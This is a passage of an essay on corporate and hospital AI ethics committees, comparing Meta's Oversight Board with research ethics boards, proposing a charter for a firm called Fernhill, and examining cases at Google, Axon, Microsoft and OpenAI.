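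Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), defend its model in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and report that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's count of 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025. These numbers show that Meta takes the Board seriously on many points. However, the 75% figure comes from the Board itself and counts partly adopted recommendations the same as fully adopted ones. Members who want a good record also have a reason to recommend things that Meta will accept.

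The trust protects money that Meta has already paid, but it doesn't guarantee the next payment. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and might stop it after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. In May, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. Neither side disclosed the sum, according to Quartz (2026), but Meta had earlier promised at least $30 million a year. The whole Board therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta as 2028 approaches, even though no member loses a fee for one unwelcome ruling.

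Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies that have irrevocable funding and fixed terms, publish their reasons, and clearly separate binding decisions from advice. The Oversight Board followed in October with *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers. The proposed features are sensible, but the Board has an interest in the idea, because one option in its talks with Meta was a new body that would do similar work for other technology companies.

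| | US research ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases it sees | Most federally funded research on people | Those it picks from users' appeals and Meta's referrals |
| If it makes no decision | The study can't start | Meta's decision stands |
| What it can require | Changes, refusal, or an end to a study | Restoring or removing a post |
| Outside members | At least one | All |
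| Who pays | The institution, or the sponsor if the board is commercial | Meta, through a trust |
| Time | Often months | Up to 90 days to pick a case and about 90 more to decide it, or 30 if urgent |
| Published reasons | Rarely | Yes, with unnamed dissents |

The research board has the more useful default for an AI launch, because nothing goes ahead until it agrees. The Oversight Board is better at giving reasons in public and protecting members' positions, but its standard timetable would be far too slow for Fernhill, which argued over a three-week delay.

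### Triage

A committee of part-time members can study perhaps one or two projects a month, so someone has to choose which ones it reviews, a step called triage. The easiest way for a team to avoid the committee is to describe its project as routine at this step.

One approach sorts projects by how new and risky they are. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* proposes that hospitals put standard uses of AI straight into service and review them afterwards, but get a research ethics committee's approval for innovative and experimental ones first. Another approach is to score each project's risk. In *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for psychotherapy that combines AI with virtual reality, the committee receives a two-page form that includes a risk score. Practitioners must refer a project upwards if any part of its score rises by a point or the total crosses 8. Scoring treats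 projects consistently, but a cut-off invites people to rescore a project until it passes, like the bank loan officers who re-entered applications until they were approved. A short list of uses that always need review is cruder but harder to get round. Such a list could let Fernhill's parcel-delivery agent skip the committee while still requiring review of a version for hospital patients.

The product team shouldn't decide whether its own deployment is exempt from committee review. The US office that oversees research ethics boards advises institutions not to let researchers decide that their own studies are exempt, because of the conflict of interest. Random checks are a weak substitute. If skipping the committee saves a team four weeks, and Fernhill checks one exemption in five, the checks deter the team only if failing one delays it by more than 20 weeks (4 ÷ 0.2). It is easier to let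 someone with no launch target decide.

Reviews are hard to time because a committee knows little about a project at the start, and by the end the company has spent too much to give it up easily. It is probably best for the committee to review the purpose briefly at the start and the project more fully before launch. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a committee endorses or defers AI tools before anyone seeks resources for them from the IT department. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that a hospital's committee get involved before the hospital buys a tool and stay involved until the tool is retired, with a plan ready for switching it off.

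Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees review new tools but not the AI features that suppliers switch on inside software the hospital already owns. A hospital can close this gap by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to deliver new AI features switched off.

### Committees in hospitals

Many hospitals now have a committee for the AI they buy. Most of these committees consider safety, cost and ethics together. Michigan Medicine's committee, for example, is also chartered to align AI with the organisation's strategic priorities. Members of such a committee may find it hard to call a use unacceptable when they also have to promote the strategy behind it.

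An ethics committee's workload is heavy. CommonSpirit, a large American hospital group, tracks 260 active AI tools, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A committee that met monthly and spent 20 minutes a year on each tool would need meetings of more than seven hours. Many hospitals don't have a full list of their AI tools. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of American health systems had an AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the tools in use.

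Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) reports that new submissions outnumber committee decisions by nearly 3 to 2. The figure comes from a press release for the company's own guide to AI governance, so it is only a rough indication. At about that rate, a committee that received 15 proposals a month and decided 10 would have a backlog of 60 after a year, which is six months' work. A backlog like that gives members a reason to approve proposals quickly and staff a reason to bypass the committee.

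Duke University's health system reduces the load by asking for more evidence as more people use a tool. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes how this works for reusable tasks that clinicians write for an AI system that searches patients' records:

- A clinician can use a personal task straight away but must review the result each time.
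- A launch to about six to 20 users requires an evaluation of at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety.
- Release to everyone eligible needs central approval, followed by continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to the people who govern the system.

Only two tasks had completed the last step when the researchers wrote their paper. That could mean the checks are strict or slow, or that few clinicians wanted to share their tasks. The scheme began during the study, and nobody had independently validated its thresholds. Counting users is a sensible way to limit accidents but would be a poor test of acceptability, because software that listened to six nurses for signs of irritation would raise the same objection as software that listened to 6,000.

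There is more advice on how to design AI committees than evidence on how well they work. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found 19 governance frameworks among 10,175 records, and *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that real implementations are still rare in the literature. There is still no good evidence that hospitals with an AI committee harm fewer patients than those without one.

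A committee that approved a tool also has a reason to overlook later signs that the tool was a mistake. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that failures be reviewed by a group that is independent of the tool's developers, has no part in dealings with its supplier, and has the authority to assign repairs and check that they are done. A hospital could also keep the people who approved the tool out of that group. Committees can keep their own rules up to date too. Cleveland Clinic reviews its AI policy every year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*.

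### A charter for Fernhill

Fernhill could run a small committee with a one-page charter for about £39,000 a year: £24,000 for three outside members who each work ten days at £800 a day, and £15,000 for expert advice.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The committee decides whether a use is acceptable. The risk reviewer estimates how likely it is to fail. | Nobody can offer a good test score as proof that Fernhill should sell the product. |
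| 2. It must review software that infers emotions, health or beliefs; work for police, armed forces or intelligence services; and uses on people who can't easily refuse, such as employees and patients. | A fixed list leaves less room for argument than a risk score. |
| 3. The company secretary sorts projects, and any two members can call one in. | The product manager's bonus depends on the launch date, and the secretary's pay doesn't. |
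| 4. The first review comes before Fernhill signs a contract or spends two weeks of engineering time. The second comes before launch. | Refusing is cheapest before anyone has promised the product to a customer. |
| 5. The members are two employees from outside product and sales, and three outsiders, one of them nominated by a group that represents workers or patients. None owns Fernhill shares or works for a customer. | The employees know the company, and the outsiders can outvote them without risking their careers. |
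| 6. Members serve one four-year term for a fixed fee, which the directors set aside in advance. The directors can remove them only for misconduct. | A member who votes no has no renewal to lose, and managers can't cut the fee. |
| 7. A project on the list needs three votes in favour. If the committee hasn't answered within 15 working days of receiving a full file, the directors can set it a final date. | Silence doesn't let a project through, and members can't kill one by never answering. |
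| 8. Only the full board of directors can overrule the committee, by a recorded vote, and it must publish its reasons within 30 days. | The directors stay responsible for the company but have to defend the decision under their own names. |
| 9. Members can see test results, question employees in private and commission outside advice. The committee's annual report lists every request for information that Fernhill refused. | Members don't have to rely on the product team's summary, and refusing them has a cost. |
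| 10. The report also counts cases, refusals, delays and overrulings. Any member may publish a signed dissent after Fernhill has had ten days to remove personal data and trade secrets. | Fernhill can't advertise the committee's approval while hiding the objections. |
| 11. Each approval lapses after a year, or sooner if the customer changes how it uses the product. | A tool bought to train call-centre staff could later help a manager choose whom to dismiss. |

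## Why ethics committees fail

Several clauses in Fernhill's charter guard against things that have gone wrong at real companies. Google closed an ethics council before it had met. Most of Axon's ethics board resigned after the chief executive announced a product without consulting them. But the same board had earlier persuaded the company to keep face recognition off police body cameras for six years.

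### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders to consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The announcement didn't mention any power to stop or delay a product.

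Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was a member of Google's ethics council. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Mobile World Live reported that the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti left within a week, saying the council wasn't the "right forum". Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

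The immediate cause of the failure of Google's ethics council was the choice of members, which Google hadn't explained. Several experts MIT Technology Review consulted thought the council's design was also at fault. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, compared having only one philosopher on the council to having only one lawyer on a legal council. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers change continually. A team with a question the week after a meeting would have waited almost three months for an answer.

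A less divisive membership would probably have prevented the petition, but the council would still have had no authority. The employees who signed the petition had more effect on Google in nine days than the council did, even though they had no formal say over the council.

### How Axon's board stopped a product

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and is the leading American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board to advise on new products but not to approve them. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon promised to discuss any ethically doubtful product with the board before launching it. Members had to keep products in development confidential but could speak freely about any that Axon made public. Axon's AI staff could also take concerns to a board member who served as ombudsperson.

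The board concluded in its report that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It also objected to judging the software by its overall accuracy. If a camera scans 10,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a police watch list, software that never recognises anyone is right about the other 9,990 and so 99.9% accurate. The board preferred to measure how often the software misses a wanted person and how often it picks out an innocent one.

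Axon agreed the same day to keep face recognition off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019). An advisory board had stopped a product that some police forces wanted. However, the advice may have been fairly easy to follow, because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, also cited technical limitations. Smith promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

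In December 2025 Axon began testing facial recognition on body-worn cameras with about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, using watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith (2025) argued in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become much more accurate and the rules clearer, and called the trial research, not a launch. Officers saw no matches during the trial because staff analysed them later at the station. Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or testing. A fault then stopped the matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

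The board's reasoning made this reversal easier. In 2018 more than 40 civil rights and community groups had told the board that real-time face recognition could never be fit to sell. The board left that question open and based its recommendation on error rates. Unlike an objection to identifying people in the street, an objection to error rates weakens as the software improves.

### Nine resignations over armed drones

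In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about a plan to mount Tasers on drones. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew Axon could reject this advice, so they also set out the safeguards a trial would need.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. Friedman had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

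Nine of the 13 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had also broken its promise to consult them. The promise had depended entirely on Smith's willingness to keep it, since nobody on the board could delay an announcement.

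Axon paused the drone project within days, as Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported. The board members' resignations probably helped, but many other people were also objecting. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose lawyer had sat on the board, thanked both the members and the people who had protested on social media. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, so the pause didn't end its interest in drones.

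In late 2022 Axon created a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Schuett and colleagues note that it gives feedback on only a limited number of products. When Smith announced the Edmonton trial, he wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" this council, but he didn't say whether its members had supported the trial.

### Microsoft kept its committee and cut its team

Microsoft's Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leaders. Eric Horvitz, who helped set it up, said in 2018 that its advice had led Microsoft to turn down significant sales, though he didn't name the customers.

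Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products. One former member recalled that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In March 2023 it laid off the remaining members, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

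Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, explained the cut. He said the pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. The recording is unusually direct evidence that pressure to launch weakened an ethics team. It is less informative about the final cut in March, which was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

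The team had also warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. It proposed blocking the artists' names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in some countries without blocking the names. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

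Montgomery described the October cut as moving ethics work into the product teams. Microsoft also said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. But a specialist inside a product team answers to managers who face the pressure Montgomery described. Aether didn't fail the way Google's council did, but its principles had less chance of affecting products once the people who translated them for designers had gone.

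### OpenAI's advisers and adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says their job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Hours later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff. The council's eight members later unanimously warned against the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would get access. At one point, OpenAI's age check was mistaking about 12% of minors for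 adults.

OpenAI carried on with the plan but postponed the launch, then shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to all three groups. Investors had also seen xAI's chatbot, Grok, generate illegal sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

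The outcome matched the council's advice, but OpenAI went on developing the product for months after the council objected. The advisers may have given worried employees and investors a respectable argument, but the investors might have stopped the product without them. The council would have been more useful if OpenAI had asked for its opinion before Altman announced the plan, when dropping it would have embarrassed nobody.

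### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Ethics washing means adopting ethical language, principles or committees mainly to look responsible, without changing much about how the company behaves. Frimpong's term "ethics suppression" describes a different problem, in which oversight formally exists but has little influence on decisions. The company's commitments may be sincere and its reviewers may work hard, but the reviewers lose influence because deadlines get shorter, nobody has the authority to delay a launch, or several departments share responsibility and none can settle a dispute.

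| What an outsider can look for | Ethics washing | Ethics suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's early record | It never changed anything that mattered to the company | It changed some products |
| What happens when competition increases | Little, because the committee had no influence to lose | Reviews get shorter, staff leave or managers stop answering objections |
| What might help | Publishing the committee's advice and the company's response | Guaranteed time for reviews and the power to delay a launch |

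Microsoft's ethics and society team is a fairly good example of suppression. Axon's first board had changed several products before Smith bypassed it, which suggests that it was suppressed too. Google's council didn't last long enough to tell.

Frimpong worked alone from public documents about four firms and interviewed nobody. Frimpong chose firms with documented disputes over AI, so it isn't surprising that the study found tension at each one. The signs of conflict were less visible at Microsoft, but Frimpong still treats it as evidence that well-developed oversight can lose influence. The study is useful for naming the problem, but it can't establish how common suppression is or whether competition causes it.

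### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", the people whose job is to handle ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. They found that these staff had to fit their work around three common industry beliefs: that talented engineers can work out ethics for themselves, that most problems have a technical fix, and that a company can do only what the market will reward.

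An ethics owner at Fernhill could therefore get support for a tool that detects data leaks much more easily than for a debate about whether to help police list protest organisers. In his comments on Google's council, Metcalf called the first the daily business of reducing harm and the second a judgement about how to order society justly. He thought companies were "amenable to the former, and terrified of the latter".

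Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They often had no authority to make anyone cooperate, so they had to win over product teams one at a time. Product launches took priority, and ethical concerns were hard to express in the numbers managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on. If someone needs six months to earn a team's trust and the company reorganises every year, they spend half their time rebuilding trust.

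The people who raised concerns took a personal risk, because colleagues could blame them for a delay. The risk was greater for workers from marginalised groups.

Both studies are small and rely on what ethics staff told researchers, so they can't show how often a concern changed a product. Later research points to some change, such as the dedicated roles that Deng and colleagues noted in their review of 161 studies. None of this research followed the same companies for years, so it doesn't show whether ethics staff have gained influence or companies have just hired more of them.

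### Does a powerless committee only lend its name?

Many critics think an advisory committee makes a company look responsible while leaving its decisions unchanged. Smith's reference to Axon's new council, for example, may lead readers to assume that the council approved of the Edmonton trial, although Smith never said so. The technology writer Adam Greenfield welcomed the end of Google's council because it removed a "fig leaf".

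An advisory committee can still influence a company if ignoring its advice has a price. Suppose Fernhill's committee could only advise, and its members could publish their dissent. If a published dissent had a 25% chance of losing Fernhill £2 million of other business, the expected cost of ignoring the committee would be

0.25 × £2,000,000 = £500,000

If the directors considered only money, they would follow the committee's advice to turn down a £300,000 contract for the call-centre software, but they would still accept the £3 million police contract. The committee would therefore have very little influence over the decisions that matter most to the company.

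Advice can also change someone's mind when they have nothing to lose by following it, especially early in a project. Axon's board persuaded the company to train its staff about unconscious bias and to set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. These gains were modest, and they would not have required anyone at Axon to give up a major product.

Committee members can also tell outsiders what a company is planning. Members who resigned from Axon's board wrote that serving on it had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were considering, which they could use to inform lawmakers. In January 2023 they published a report on their concerns about the Taser drone (Policing Project, 2023). They could discuss the drone despite their confidentiality agreements because Axon had made it public. If Axon had quietly tested it with one police force, those agreements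 might have kept them silent. An employee who spoke out would have had to rely on whistleblower law for protection.

Resigning in public is an adviser's strongest move because it takes away the good name the company wanted. But each member can resign only once, and the company can then choose a more agreeable replacement. The four members who stayed on Axon's board couldn't have repeated the effect by resigning later. The threat of resignation therefore works best before anyone has resigned, and it works only if executives believe that several members would leave together.

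Critics of ethics committees are right about those that can't publish anything and whose members would never resign. Such a committee may be worse than none, because its existence reassures customers. A committee whose members can speak publicly is still weak without a veto, but it makes some bad decisions harder to take.

### Can appointing people settle a moral disagreement?

People disagree about police surveillance because they want different things, so whoever appoints an ethics committee largely determines what it decides. If Axon had replaced three of the eight members who voted against the drone trial with people who supported it, the vote would have been 7–5 in favour. When Google tried to appoint a committee with a range of political views, thousands of its own employees rejected it.

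The people with the strongest objections may also refuse to join. Axon invited members of civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, partly because of the confidentiality agreements. The groups that wrote to the board in 2018 argued that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. Because only people willing to work with a company will join its committee, the committee will tend to be milder than one the public would choose.

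One defence of ethics committees is that the executive who would otherwise decide is no more neutral than they are. Judges and legislators also disagree, but their decisions can still command respect if they follow known rules and give reasons. Axon's board members disagreed about the drone trial, yet they could still specify what safeguards it would need.

A committee can also conclude that the company shouldn't make the decision. In 2019 Axon's board recommended that no city or state adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. Edmonton's police force announced its trial the same day the privacy commissioner's office received its privacy assessment, leaving no time for an outside review before the announcement. A committee with the power to delay the trial could have made Axon wait for that review without deciding whether face recognition is right or wrong.

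This defence doesn't justify every appointment, because a company that picks all the members itself is still choosing who may object. Even if an outside group nominates some members, as in Fernhill's charter, a committee can't speak for everyone affected.

### Will a company pay for its own restraint?

The salaries of ethics staff are usually the smallest part of what they cost a company. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion in yearly revenue. Suppose the seven remaining members of its ethics and society team cost $300,000 each, or $2.1 million a year. If their objections delayed a product enough to reduce Microsoft's market share by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would lose $200 million in yearly revenue, about 95 times what it spent on the team.

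A company can spend generously on ethics staff as long as they don't slow anything down, and lose interest when they do, so the size of the ethics budget doesn't show whether the staff have any influence.

Companies sometimes hold back a harmful product because it could also be expensive for them. According to the Microsoft memo, angry artists could damage the company's brand. OpenAI's investors, who would normally want more revenue, helped stop adult mode after the scandal over Grok. An ethics committee can point out such risks before they become scandals. But the business case for restraint is as limited as the business case for safety, because the people on a police watch list are not Axon's customers.

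Outside money would make a committee less dependent on the company it judges. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, suggested that Google and other companies put a share of their profits into a common fund for research on AI ethics. A similar fund could pay for ethics committees. A company would then find it harder to punish a committee by cutting its budget, although it could still stop contributing if the fund was voluntary.

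A legal duty to contribute would solve that problem but would not make companies take the committee's advice. An American university that defies its research ethics board risks losing federal research money, but Google faced no such risk when it closed its council.
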